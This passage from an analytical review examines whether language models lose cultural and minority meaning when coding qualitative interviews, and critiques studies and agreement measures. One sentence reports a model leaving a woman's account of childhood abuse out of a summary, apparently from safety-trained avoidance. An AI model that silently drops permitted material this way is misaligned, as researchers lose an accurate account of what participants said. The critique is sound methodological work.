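Khan and colleagues also found that models disagreed with one another, though they tested this on intensifiers, such as "very" and "completely", rather than on traditional terms. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 each listed the intensifiers in the transcripts. The researchers compared the lists using Cohen's kappa, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The three pairs of models scored −0.26, −0.01 and 0.21.

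The method exaggerates the disagreement. Kappa normally gives credit for words that both models ignore, but the researchers included only words that at least one model had flagged. They used the same list to compare a formal prompt with a friendly one, and there the score could not have been above zero. Suppose that two prompts find 20 words in common and ten more each. They agree on 20 of the 40 words, or 50%. Since each prompt flags 75% of the list, the agreement expected by chance is 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%, and kappa is:

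(0.5 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = −0.33

Two prompts that shared two-thirds of their words would therefore seem to agree less than expected by chance. The intensifiers also came from GPT-4's English translations, so some of them may reflect the translation rather than what the speaker said.

The study claims that models will mistake culturally fluent debunking for misinformation. A debunker who wants to persuade believers may use traditional language, and a model that associates such language with false claims might flag the debunker too. This is plausible, but Khan and colleagues did not test it. They never asked a model whether a video promoted or debunked cow urine, and only six of the 30 videos debunked it. Their word counts are also evidence against it. Promotional videos contained about 4.4 traditional terms per 100 words and debunking videos about 1.0, so even a crude rule based on traditional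 language would usually have separated the two.

They also argue that better prompts cannot give models the cultural understanding they lack. They compared prompts that differed in tone and in their use of examples. None is described as explaining the religious background, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether such an explanation would help.

*Dharma, Data and Deception* (Munir, Kandala and colleagues, 2026), a companion study with several of the same researchers, gives a more favourable picture. Six models tagged 14 persuasive tactics in the transcripts of 100 videos, and human raters then accepted or rejected the tags. On average, the raters accepted 95.5% of the tags for appeals to tradition or religion, compared with 88.8% for scientific jargon. They accepted fewer of the tags for tactics that speakers tend to leave implicit, such as rebuttal (79.2%). But the raters agreed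 with one another on only 69% of the rebuttal tags, so people found these difficult too.

The study's headline figure of 90.1% is the agreement between the human raters, not the accuracy of the models. The raters accepted about 92% of the tags overall, and two people accepting tags at random at that rate would agree about 85% of the time, so the observed agreement is only about five percentage points above chance.

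A more serious limitation is that the raters saw only what the models had tagged, so the study did not measure what the models missed. The differences between models suggest that some missed a lot. GPT-4o tagged 0.25 appeals to tradition or religion per 100 words, and GPT-5 tagged 0.61. Raters accepted about 90% of each model's tags overall, so most of GPT-5's additional tags were probably valid. Some of the apparent cultural blindness in studies of GPT-4o may therefore be a weakness of an older model.

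Even a complete set of accurate tags could lose local meaning. Promoters of cow urine as a remedy call it *sanjeevani*, the herb that brings a dying warrior back to life in the Hindu epic the *Ramayana*. "Appeal to tradition" is an accurate tag for both that word and a remark that someone's grandmother used the remedy, but it leaves out the promise of rescue from death that many Indian viewers would hear in *sanjeevani*. Munir and colleagues add that cow urine has political associations in India and that sellers rely on networks of trust among people with similar politics, which a tag for tradition or religion does not convey either.

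### Which losses are cultural

Several of these losses also occur when the speakers' culture is close to that of the training text. In *Free-Text Responses in a Nationally Representative Experimental Survey about End-of-Life Care Choices*, GPT-4o produced broad themes such as "quality of life" without exploring the motives or values behind people's choices. Unlike the model, the human analysts identified a theme about caregivers who felt a duty to extend a relative's life. If the survey had taken place in Kenya or Japan, readers might have been quick to blame this omission on gaps in the model's training on local family values.

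British research with better safeguards shows a similar pattern, so closer agreement on descriptive themes than on interpretive ones is not specific to Japanese interviews. *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research* (2026) compared three AI systems with two human analysts in a blinded study. Agreement with an expert panel was highest on descriptive themes, such as difficulty in getting health care.

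The Ugandan researchers present their main result as consistent with earlier studies in which models produced codes similar to people's but weaker themes and quotations. One of these studies, *Comparing GPT-4 and Human Researchers in Health Care Data Analysis* (2024), also used Versa, but its participants were 20 American men with a urological condition, 17 of them white.

Broad themes and false quotations are therefore weak evidence of cultural bias by themselves. The loss of words such as "jerrycan" is a better candidate, but, as with the Rohingya coding errors, only a comparison with interviews from a well-documented society could show that the cause is cultural. Researchers could choose 50 distinctive everyday expressions from each set of transcripts and count how many survive in the final reports. The results might look like these invented ones:

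| Expressions that survive | Ugandan interviews | American interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' report | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Model's report | 5 of 50 | 15 of 50 |

If a model kept 15 fewer expressions than researchers did in American interviews and 25 fewer in Ugandan ones, the first 15 would reflect ordinary summarising and the additional ten would be evidence of a cultural loss. The Ugandan study includes no Western comparison, and neither do the Kenyan, Japanese or Indian studies.

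The same method could show whether models misquote local speech more than other speech. A model might be more likely to alter an unusual phrase than a common one, for example by turning "I cannot dig" into "I cannot work". Researchers would need to record which words the model changed, as well as how many quotations were wrong.

Even if every interview loses the same amount of detail, some can still be misunderstood more than others, because readers fill gaps from their own experience. An American doctor who reads that an American patient has trouble with "physical activity" can guess that this means stairs, shopping and housework. If the same words describe a woman in rural Uganda, the doctor may not think of hoeing or carrying 20 litres of water.

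## Minority groups and rare views within a country or a dataset

People from the same country, or even the same village, disagree. An analysis can capture the majority view and still miss rarer ones. Whether a language model makes this worse depends partly on which majority's views it reproduces.

### Two kinds of majority

An interpretation can be common in a model's training text or among the people in a particular dataset. The table sorts invented remarks from forty interviews with Zimbabwean mothers.

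| | Common in the training text | Rare in the training text |
|---|---|---|
| **Common in the interviews** | The bus to the clinic costs too much. | A mother-in-law advises waiting, to share the burden of deciding. |
| **Rare in the interviews** | A husband forbids his wife to go to the clinic. | A mother paid for the bus by selling tomatoes at the clinic gate, until the clinic banned it. |

A model should have little trouble with the bus fare, but it could misread the mother-in-law's advice in every interview, no matter how many mothers mention it. The husband's ban is easy to recognise because it is a standard story in English-language writing on women's health, but a summary of the main points may leave it out. The model could misread the tomato seller's complaint, and the summary may also omit it, although it may be the easiest complaint for the clinic to fix.

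These problems need different solutions. Counting every point would keep the analysis from leaving out the wife whose husband forbids her to go, but it would not help if the model had already coded the mother-in-law's advice as "lack of autonomy".

A model's emphasis can also differ from that of the people in the dataset. *DOCKET* (2026) compares models' comments on proposed US regulations with comments from the public. Procedural points were a minority of people's claims, at 16%, but made up 60% of the models' claims. Claims based on experience almost disappeared from the models' comments, at 0.8%. According to the paper, a tool that summarises comments is likely to have the same lean. The lean may be weaker in summaries, though, because the model is working from other people's words.

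### How summarising in stages drops rare views

A hundred long interviews may be too much text for a model to process at once. *Automated Summarization of Financial News Using Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a common solution called map-reduce, in which the model summarises each chunk of text separately and then combines the summaries. GPT-4o analysed the Ugandan fistula interviews in much the same way.

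Suppose 5 of 100 people say the nurses mock them. The researcher splits the interviews into ten batches of ten, and each batch summary keeps only points made by at least two people. If the five are all in different batches, their complaint appears in none of the summaries. Applying the same rule to all 100 interviews at once would have kept it. If 40 people complain about bus fares, four in each batch, all ten summaries include that complaint. Someone who reads only the summaries might think that everyone worries about fares and nobody has a problem with the nurses.

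If the researcher assigns interviews to batches at random, the chance that all five people land in different batches is:

(90/99) × (80/98) × (70/97) × (60/96) ≈ 33%

The first fraction is the chance that the second person avoids the first person's batch, and so on. The complaint therefore reaches at least one batch summary about 67% of the time. If the final summary also keeps only points that appear in at least two batch summaries, the complaint reaches the final summary only when two batches each contain two or more of the five people, which happens about 10% of the time.

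Sorting the interviews by village does not necessarily help. If all five people who complained about the nurses live in one village, they make up half of that batch, so the complaint is prominent in its summary. The final step would still drop the complaint because it appears in no other summary.

Asking a model for "the main points" can have a similar effect to a fixed threshold, although models do not normally apply one. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes many summarising systems as relying on frequency and so favouring majority views. It uses the term "opinion smoothing" for merging varied opinions into a single sentiment.

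Later stages cannot repair the loss. *ConCise* (2026) explains why with a result from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Z be a detail from an early batch, S₁ the summary of that batch and S₂ a later summary written from S₁ and new material that does not repeat the detail. Then:

I(Z; S₂) ≤ I(Z; S₁)

Here I measures how much information a summary contains about the detail. If S₁ contains no information about the nurses, S₂ can't either, however good the model is, so someone has to go back to the transcripts to recover it.

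*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) describes earlier findings that many models ignore material in the middle of a long text when they process it all at once. The same body of research found that summarising in stages helped with scientific papers but made summaries worse in every other domain tested.

Another option is to have the model code every interview and then count the codes across all of them, so that five complaints count as five. This works only if the codes and themes stay specific. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), a model produced fewer and larger themes than a human analyst. A large theme such as "quality of care" could easily hide the code "mocked by nurses".

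### Rare codes are hard for any method

Even with a fixed codebook, models agree less with people on rare codes. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Fall Short in Deductive Coding*, tested this on Chinese-language conversations in which medical students questioned a simulated patient. GPT-4o's agreement with the human codes (Cohen's kappa) was 0.75 for routine background questions, which made up 54% of the data. For the eight codes that each covered less than 5% of the data, kappa ranged from 0.11 to 0.50.

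The rare codes often mattered most. For example, asking "Does the pain get worse when climbing stairs?" tests a possible cause of the pain, which is a sign of good clinical reasoning. In a follow-up test, GPT models often gave such questions one of the common codes instead.

This is weak evidence that language models in particular neglect rare views. Small classifiers trained on the human codes scored at or near zero on four of the same eight codes. Kappa also tends to be low for rare codes. If a model finds 80% of the true cases of a code and wrongly applies it to 5% of the other passages, kappa is 0.75 when the code applies to half of all passages, but only 0.22 when it applies to 1% of them. Kappa is lower for the rare code because wrong uses of the code outnumber correct ones by about six to one.

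### Minority opinions in American deliberations

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) has the most detailed measurements of how models treat minority opinions. The researchers collected short written opinions from Americans on ten public questions and had 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarise them.

The researchers recruited another 1,000 people for each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They asked these participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the US, and counted those who said yes as the minority. They also used a program to identify minority opinions automatically. It turned each opinion into numbers representing its meaning, grouped the opinions by stance or topic, and picked out the tenth of each group that least resembled their neighbours, such as the opinion that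 tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race.

The two methods identified mostly different people, with less than 10% overlap. Some people who felt they were in the minority had expressed quite ordinary views, such as being unsure about tariffs and wanting more data. People with unusual arguments often did not realise their arguments were unusual.

A smaller model, trained on people's ratings of summaries, then scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion. The table shows how much lower minority opinions scored than the others.

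| How the researchers chose the opinions | Questions | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|
| Participants said they were in the minority | Tariffs | Up to 0.08 |
| Participants said they were in the minority | AI | About 0.02 |
| Unusual meaning | Tariffs | 0.03 |
| Unusual meaning | AI | 0.04 |
| Unusual meaning | All ten | 0.036 |
| At random, for comparison | All ten | 0.001 |

Across the ten questions, the average gap for unusual opinions was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model, so choosing a different model would have made little difference.

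These gaps are larger than they look, because the researchers converted people's five-point ratings to the new scale by adding 1 and dividing by 8, which turned one point into 0.125. The average gap of 0.036 is therefore about 0.3 of a point on the original scale, and the largest is about 0.6.

Some gap is unavoidable, because a short summary of 1,000 opinions will be closer to the common ones. Models wrote all the summaries, so the study cannot show whether people would have represented the minority better. The scoring model's ratings also correlated only moderately with human ratings, at about 0.5 for representativeness. They may have been less reliable for unusual opinions, which are rare in any training set.

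The participants were American and wrote in English about American issues, so neither translation nor distance from American culture can explain the gap. The tendency to favour common opinions should therefore also affect interviews from Zimbabwe or Bangladesh, but the size of the gap may differ. The tomato seller's complaint may be less similar to a model's training text than an unusual American argument about tariffs is. "Minority" in this study also refers to holding an unusual opinion, not to belonging to a minority group.

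In tests of two models, an opinion's position in a list of up to 1,000 had no consistent effect on how well the summary represented it. This suggests that a model can process many short answers at once, but much longer interviews might give a different result.

### How "ableism" became "discrimination"

A model can also lose a minority group's own vocabulary when coding a single passage. In *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations*, Markelius, Dogan and colleagues (2026) studied interviews with 31 disabled university students who had tried a robot and a voice assistant designed to help them find support. A researcher with expertise in disability coded the interviews by hand, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 analysed them separately.

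One student worried that robots might have unintended views "like sexism, racism, and ableism", the last of which means prejudice against disabled people. The human code for this was "Concern over ableism and other biases", while the model's was "Concern about AI bias and discrimination".

"Discrimination" accurately covers all three prejudices, but it does not name ableism, the one most relevant to a study of disabled students. A researcher who searched the codes for "ableism" would not find this remark. An automatic check would not have caught the change either, because this pair scored highest in the study when the researchers measured how similar each human code was in meaning to the model's.

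This is a good example of the problem but not evidence of how often it happens. Markelius and colleagues examined only six passages in this way, the three with the most similar codes and the three with the least similar. One researcher rated them all, and some of her ratings seem harsh. For example, a student with anxiety had found the robot's hand movements overwhelming, which the model coded as "Excessive hand movement overwhelming for anxious users". The researcher rated this a high risk for bias because it turned a personal experience into a claim about a group. But the human code, "Anxiety could be exacerbated", is no more personal and does not mention the hands.

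A comparison of the themes covers far more of the data. The human analyst had a theme about power, which included whether students felt in control. The model spread the passages in this theme fairly evenly over three of its own themes, so a reader of its analysis would not have seen power as a separate issue. The study had only one human analyst, and a second might also have divided the passages differently.

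### Dialect, Indigenous identity, caste and sexuality

For other minorities, most of the evidence comes from tasks other than coding interviews. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research showing that AI systems understood prompts in this dialect less well than those in standard American English. This could help explain why some summaries of Black Americans' life stories matched the speakers' meaning less closely. However, Subbiah and colleagues found that summaries of white women's stories often scored just as low, so dialect is probably not the whole explanation.

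*Mod-Guide* (2026) looks at two minorities in Bangladesh, the Indigenous Chakma and Hindus. GPT-4 interpreted insensitive speech significantly differently when the researchers gave it material on how members of these communities viewed such speech. Both communities share a country with the Muslim majority, so a model adapted to "Bangladeshi culture" could still misread them.

*How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) examined caste in 7,200 stories that GPT-4 Turbo wrote about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. When the prompt did not ask for variety, socially dominant castes were heavily overrepresented relative to their share of the population, by up to 57 percentage points. Asking for "another" or "a different" story reduced this in some cases and overcorrected in others. In Odisha, these requests produced more stories about tribal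 communities, but the stories used the word "tribal" without naming a tribe, the same kind of generalisation as replacing "ableism" with "discrimination".

Seth and colleagues describe this as a winner-take-all pattern, in which a small lead in the training text becomes near-total dominance in the output. It resembles the pattern described earlier, in which GPT-4o always gives the likelier of two answers. But a model coding an interview doesn't have to choose a caste, as it does when inventing a wedding.

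Evidence is mixed on how models judge people of different castes. *FairI Tales* (2025) found negative bias against tribal groups and Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, whereas names alone made no difference in the study of Indian job interviews.

*Unequal Voices* (2025) found that models' texts about queer people differed significantly from their texts about people whose sexuality the prompt did not mention. If this difference carries over to coding, a model might code a gay man's interview about his job mainly for discrimination and overlook his complaint about the pay. Researchers could easily test this by adding or removing the mention of his sexuality and comparing the codes.

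### Dominant and local traditions in India

India shows why a country is too large a unit for judging whether a model understands a culture. Kumar and colleagues describe 22 officially recognised languages and hundreds of dialects, and customs differ as much as languages do. Brahmins, the priestly caste, commonly eat meat in West Bengal and Kashmir, though many people think of them as vegetarian.

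In *Through the Prism of Culture*, Chhikara, Kumar and Chakraborty (2025) tested models on 12 scenarios they wrote, in which a "great tradition" conflicts with a "little tradition". In anthropology, great traditions are widespread and written down, while little traditions are local and often passed on by word of mouth. Each model had to choose an answer based on either the dominant tradition or the local one, then explain its choice. In a second test, the prompt included a hint about the region or custom involved.

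| Model | Correct answers, no hint | Correct explanations, no hint | Correct answers, with hint | Correct explanations, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7 of 12 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 | 3 | 11 | 10 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10 | 5 | 9 | 9 |

Guessing would give about six correct answers, so only Gemini did clearly better than chance without a hint. All five models correctly answered that some Brahmins eat meat. None gave the expected answer about a mechanic in Uttar Pradesh who wanted to marry a woman of his own caste from his own village. Custom in much of northern India requires people to marry outside their village, but the models answered that the match was acceptable.

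Translating the scenarios into regional languages did not help. Without a hint, Gemini's score fell from ten to six and GPT-4o's stayed at seven.

The improvement with hints suggests that the models often had relevant information that they didn't use without them. But some hints nearly gave the answer. In the mechanic's case, the hint was to consider the rules on marrying outside the village. Chhikara and colleagues say that a model generated the hints automatically, yet one hint includes the name of a frog-wedding ritual that none of the models had been able to name.

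Some of the reference answers are also questionable. The researchers had discussed the cases with sociologists, but they also relied on old ethnographies because they lacked recent literature. One scenario concerns the sexual customs of the Kota, a small community in southern India, and one of its sources dates from 1938. A model that hesitated to apply such an account to Kota families today might have been right. Because the study used only 12 scenarios and models from 2024, it is more useful for showing what kinds of mistakes to look for than for measuring how common they are now.

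Popular culture can also make one group's customs dominant within India. *DOSA* (2024) tested whether models could identify cultural items from different Indian states, and found that they tended to confuse similar items and favour the more popular one. It gives the example of Karwa Chauth, a festival specific to Punjabi culture but well known from Bollywood films, and Teej, a festival celebrated mainly in Uttar Pradesh and Rajasthan. If a woman in Rajasthan described Teej in an interview, a model might take it for Karwa Chauth, and a foreign reader could miss the error because both festivals are Indian.

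A model could therefore estimate India's average survey answers accurately and still misinterpret people in a particular village. Tests of whether a model matches a country's values, like those described earlier, cannot detect this.

### When a rare view matters

Leaving out a rare view is sometimes fine. One participant in the deliberation study used AI to help ferment kombucha, and a summary for policymakers can safely omit that. But if one of forty mothers says that a nurse hit her baby, the report must include it. Both remarks are rare, so frequency can't be used to choose between them, and someone has to decide what the study is for. Including every unusual remark would make the serious ones harder to find, and giving five people as much space as the other 95 would mislead readers about how common their view is.

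Models can also omit serious events for reasons other than rarity. The psychology researchers who checked summaries for Subbiah and colleagues noticed that one summary left out a woman's detailed account of being sexually abused as a child. Each summary covered only one person, so other people's more common experiences could not have displaced hers. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the model avoid the subject.

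People also miss or ignore views. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined three governments' public consultations on AI and found that none of them was truly responsive to citizens' concerns. Colombia published its final plan six days after its consultation closed, with the draft's structure and content intact. This evidence is about officials ignoring comments in general rather than analysts missing rare ones. In the Kenyan study of girls and young women, the human investigators considered some of GPT-4o's sub-themes too minor to count. To find out whether people or models lose more rare views, researchers would need to list the points made by only a few people, then check how many appear in reports by several human teams and several models.

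A model can also look for exceptions if the prompt asks for them. *Gavel* (2026) tested summaries of long legal cases, in which leading models most often missed rare items such as the terms of a settlement. When a model instead went through the documents chunk by chunk and filled in a checklist, the share of items found rose by 28.2 percentage points on average. Working in stages helped because the checklist specified what to look for in each chunk. A checklist for the Zimbabwean interviews could include mistreatment by nurses, but a researcher who didn't already know about the tomato seller would be unlikely to include her.

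## Studies that find good performance, and what agreement with human coders shows

Many studies report that models code qualitative data nearly as well as people. These studies are relevant to cultural bias because a model with a large bias should do badly on data from poorer countries. Across the studies that Kempny and colleagues reviewed, agreement between models and human coders ranged from 36% to 99%. That range partly reflects how hard the tasks were, and may also reflect the choice of measure, because the same coding can score 95% on one measure and zero on another.

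### Three measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement. Suppose a person and a model both decide whether the code "transport cost" applies to each of ten answers. If they make the same decision about eight, their agreement is 80%.

Cohen's kappa adjusts for chance agreement. If the person and the model each applied the code to five of the ten answers, they would be expected to agree half the time by chance. Their 80% agreement is 30 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 50, so kappa is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

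The Jaccard index compares two sets, such as the codes that two coders give to one answer. It divides the number of codes they share by the number of distinct codes either one used. If a human coder chooses "transport cost", "family influence" and "distress", and a model chooses the first two and "worry", they share two of four codes and the index is 0.5.

The measures can differ widely when a code is rare. Suppose 5 of 100 mothers say the nurses mock them, and the model never applies the code for this.

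| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 95 / 100 | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.95 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95) | 0 |
| Jaccard index | 0 / 5 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | (0.95 − 0.049) / (1 − 0.049) | 0.95 |

The last measure, AC1, estimates chance agreement differently. Marston and colleagues note that some researchers prefer it when codes are rare, because kappa can then be misleadingly low. In this example, AC1 gives an almost perfect score to a model that missed every case.

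Percent agreement and kappa can also diverge in real data. In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 scored 60 interviews with American mathematics teachers. On one theme, the model agreed with the human scores 93% of the time, but kappa was only 0.20, which implies that nearly all the interviews had the same score. Taking the most common answer from ten runs raised agreement to 97% and kappa to 0.49. That increase in agreement represents about two interviews, so kappa can change substantially when only a few scores change.

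### The humanitarian benchmark

In April 2026, Marston and colleagues tested 20 models on their 150 answers about unmet needs in a refugee camp. They ran many of the models with different amounts of reasoning, making 46 versions in all. The models had to give each answer one main code out of nine: food, medical treatment, physical safety, income, education, water and sanitation, discrimination, other needs, or no relevant need.

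Two people with experience of coding humanitarian interviews first coded the 150 answers independently. They disagreed about eight, and a lead researcher settled those. Each model then coded every answer seven times, with the same codebook wording.

The leading models matched the experts' codes 87% to 93% of the time. When they did not, they usually chose another need the speaker had stressed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ranked first, chose an irrelevant code less than 1% of the time. Mistral Large 3 matched the experts only 30% of the time.

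A weakness that matters for local meaning is not visible in the overall figures. The table shows five of the models. Marston and colleagues report bands rather than exact scores for particular kinds of answer.

| Model | All 150 answers | 19 answers about discrimination | 47 answers with slang or metaphor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.6% | Above 91% | Above 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 80–91% | 65–75% |
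| GPT-oss-120b | 88.3% | Below 80% | 65–75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.4% | Above 91% | Above 75% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.6% | Below 80% | Below 65% |

GPT-5.4 miscoded about 14 answers. If it got at most 75% of the 47 figurative answers right, about 12 of those errors were among them and only about two were in the rest of the set. Ambiguity alone doesn't explain this, because the experts disagreed about only eight answers in the whole set and so agreed on at least 39 of the 47 figurative ones (83%).

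Models that did badly on discrimination tended to code the service someone had been refused, such as medical care, and miss the reason for the refusal. Thirteen of the 14 best models had disproportionate trouble with physical safety. Marston and colleagues suggest that people often only hint at such needs because naming a threat can be dangerous.

They also write that several models match "average human coders", but they did not measure average coders. They argue, plausibly, that most aid agencies leave coding to busy staff without much training, who would probably be less consistent than the two experts. The models did slightly worse than the experts themselves. If the lead researcher always chose one of the two codes in dispute, the experts matched the final codes 97% of the time on average. This comparison is biased towards the experts, though, because the final codes were mostly their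 own.

The benchmark has no results by country or language, because Claude wrote every answer in English. It shows that good models can apply a short codebook to the kinds of needs refugees describe, but it did not test them on refugees' own words. KoboToolbox, which created the benchmark, also offers AI-assisted coding in its software, although the two experts had no part in writing the models' prompts.

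### Moroccan students on leishmaniasis scars

The best evidence of good performance on real answers from a lower-income country comes from Morocco. Bennis and Mouwafaq (2025), in *Advancing AI-driven thematic analysis in qualitative research*, used responses from 448 high-school students who were asked how someone with a scar from cutaneous leishmaniasis, a skin infection spread by sandflies, was likely to feel. A multinational team that included anthropologists and sociologists had analysed the answers for a 2017 study.

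Nine models sorted the responses into five categories: a negative psychological effect, no effect, a mixed effect, no clear answer and a blank. A professor of public health did the same by hand. On the first attempt, the models' kappa with the 2017 codes ranged from 0.63 for Gemini 2.0 to 0.79 for ChatGPT o1-Pro. The professor scored 0.74, lower than five of the nine models, although the margins of error overlap. He reached 0.82 on his second attempt, but only after rechecking the answers on which he had differed from the 2017 codes, which the models did not get to do.

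The study also allows a small check for group-dependent error, using the 63 written answers from students who had had the disease themselves. Girls' and boys' answers did not differ significantly in the 2017 codes (p = 0.65) or in any model's codes, but they did in the professor's first coding (p = 0.01). He put seven of the 32 boys' answers and none of the 31 girls' in the category for no clear answer, where the 2017 team had put only one boy's. When Bennis and Mouwafaq added 16 blank responses, 12 of them from boys, the difference also became significant in at least four models' codes, but not in the 2017 codes. People can therefore create false differences between groups too, and in this case a person did so more readily than the models.

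This is evidence against a large bias in simple coding. It is limited, though, because the task was mainly to identify whether distress was present. A model can do that without understanding what a facial scar means for a Moroccan girl's chances of marriage.

The study's most striking result is a perfect Jaccard index of 1.00 for four models on sub-themes, but this is much weaker evidence of agreement with human coders. Bennis and Mouwafaq had the AI search tool Perplexity, rather than people, derive the list of 24 sub-themes from the article published in 2017. Each of the nine models then analysed the students' answers four times, and the researchers used Google's NotebookLM to check which of the 24 sub-themes appeared in the results.

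This evaluation is circular because AI systems both produced the reference answers and scored the models against them. If all of them tend to turn a Moroccan expression of distress into "anxiety", their answers will match closely even though the original expression has been lost. NotebookLM was also one of the nine models tested, though it did not obviously favour itself, since its score of 0.63 was the lowest.

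The calculation also ignored anything extra that a model produced. Llama 3.1 matched 19 of the 24 sub-themes, and the study computed its score as:

19 / (24 + 19 − 19) = 0.79

The second 19 should have been the total number of sub-themes that Llama produced, including any that matched nothing on the list. Suppose a model produced 60 sub-themes, including all 24 on the list. The true Jaccard index would be 24 / 60 = 0.40, but this method would give 1.00. This method measures recall, the share of the list that a model covered, and pooling four outputs makes high recall easier to reach.

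### When an expert judges without knowing the source

In all these studies, a model scores lower whenever it disagrees with the human codes, even if its reading is better. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is fair. Three trained people and five models coded messages that schoolteachers had sent to an AI assistant. The codebook had 72 codes, and each message received about two on average.

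Percentage agreement would have been useless in the study by Liu and colleagues, because two coders who each chose two codes, with none in common, would still agree on 68 of the 72 codes (94%). The study instead used the Jaccard index, which averaged 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model. By the usual standard of agreement with human coders, the models coded worse than people did.

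An education researcher who had taken no part in the coding then compared 855 pairs of code sets without knowing who or what had produced them. In 555 of the pairs, one set came from a person and the other from a model. The researcher had a preference in 515 of these, choosing the person's set 265 times and the model's 250 times. This is a statistical tie, though the models differed widely.

| Model | Share of decisive comparisons won against human coders |
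|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 39.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.3% |

Liu and colleagues also ranked all eight coders using a method similar to chess ratings, which includes the comparisons between models. Claude Opus came first, just ahead of the best human coder, and GPT-4o came last. The ratings imply that the expert would prefer Opus to the best human coder about 52% of the time and to GPT-4o about 71% of the time, so choosing a good model mattered more than whether the coder was a model or a person.

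In the expert's view, people had applied some codes too narrowly, even though they agreed fairly well on them. When only one side applied the code for English language skills, the expert approved of the model's use 61% of the time and the person's 30%. But for "tiered scaffolding", which means planning help for pupils at different levels, the expert approved of 86% of the human uses and 27% of the models', probably because teachers seldom state this aim outright. *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025) similarly found that experts rated models' codes higher on easy sentences and people's codes higher on complex ones.

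The main weakness is that Liu and colleagues used only one judge, and another expert might have sided with the human coders. The judge may also have preferred coding that gave each message more codes. The three best models averaged between 1.6 and 2.1 codes per message, compared with 1.5 for people, while GPT-4o left 41% of messages uncoded.

Even so, the result weakens the case for treating human consensus as the truth, and that applies to the sociologists' codes for the Rohingya interviews too. In a study of cultural bias, though, a blind judge would help only if they knew the community. An expert from London might well prefer "lack of autonomy" as the code for the Zimbabwean mother's remark, whether a person or a model had written it.

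### The comparison that would isolate cultural bias

Scores from different countries are weak evidence about culture when the tasks differ. In Tang and colleagues' best set-up, GPT-4.1 reached a kappa of 0.61 on interviews with American teachers, lower than every model's score on the Moroccan answers. But the American codebook required a judgment about how well a teacher had grasped a mathematical idea, while the Moroccan one mostly required deciding whether a sentence was sad, so the gap is little reason to think that models understand Moroccans better than Americans.

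Kim and Mitchell (2026), in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, found that accuracy varied with codebook length and with how similar the data were, neither of which need be related to culture. Models can also perform unevenly on data from a rich country with plenty of text. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), GPT-4o and two other models coded German survey answers much better in some categories than in others, enough to change the overall picture of why people take part in surveys.

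To isolate cultural bias, the matched test suggested for the Rohingya interviews would also need local and outside coders for both societies. Suppose that mothers in Iowa and in rural Zimbabwe said why they had stopped going to a clinic, in answers of similar length, and that one model coded them all with the same codebook and prompt. American and Zimbabwean coders would each code both sets. Local coders would set the reference codes for their own country, and a second group of local coders would show how far locals agree with one another. The results might look like these invented ones:

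| Share of answers that match the local reference codes | Iowa | Zimbabwe |
|---|---|---|
| Other local coders | 85% | 85% |
| Coders from the other country | 70% | 65% |
| Model | 80% | 60% |

The model trails the other local coders by 5 percentage points in Iowa and 25 in Zimbabwe. A generally weak model would trail by a similar amount in both. Locals agreed equally often in both places, as the first row shows, so the Zimbabwean answers were not simply harder. The extra 20 points would therefore be good evidence that the model had more trouble with the Zimbabwean accounts because of where they came from.

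That could still be due to ignorance of Zimbabwe rather than a bias towards American readings. When the two groups of coders read an answer differently, a model with this bias would usually give the American reading, whereas ignorance should lead to more varied mistakes.

A study could rule out translation as the cause only if the Zimbabwean mothers answered in English, or if the model coded both their Shona answers and a translation of them.

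Having coders from both places is worthwhile because people from different countries can read the same words differently. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) had people in five countries label the same English posts, and the labels from all five countries matched on only 56% of them. Labels matched less often between countries that were further apart on an index of cultural distance. A study with coders from only one country would have treated that country's labels as correct.

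### Studies that come close

No published study seems to have all these elements. The closest in design is *Lessons Without Borders?* by Wu and Piper (2026), who machine-translated plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, into all 14 countries' languages. Three readers per language then wrote down the moral of each story, so every story had both local and foreign readers. Wu and Piper also gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash the same task and told them to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country.

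The models did well by the usual standard. The morals they wrote were closer in meaning to individual readers' morals than two readers' morals were to each other, even when the readers shared a language. In a separate survey with more than 2,100 comparisons, people preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by humans, including readers from their own country.

But the morals that models drew from stories varied less across languages than the morals people drew. For one story, GPT-4o's moral mentioned justice in 12 of the 14 languages. Models also overused widely shared values such as security and kindness, and seldom mentioned rarer ones such as power or pleasure. A program that averages many readers' views could produce all of these results, and readers might like its morals because they offend nobody.

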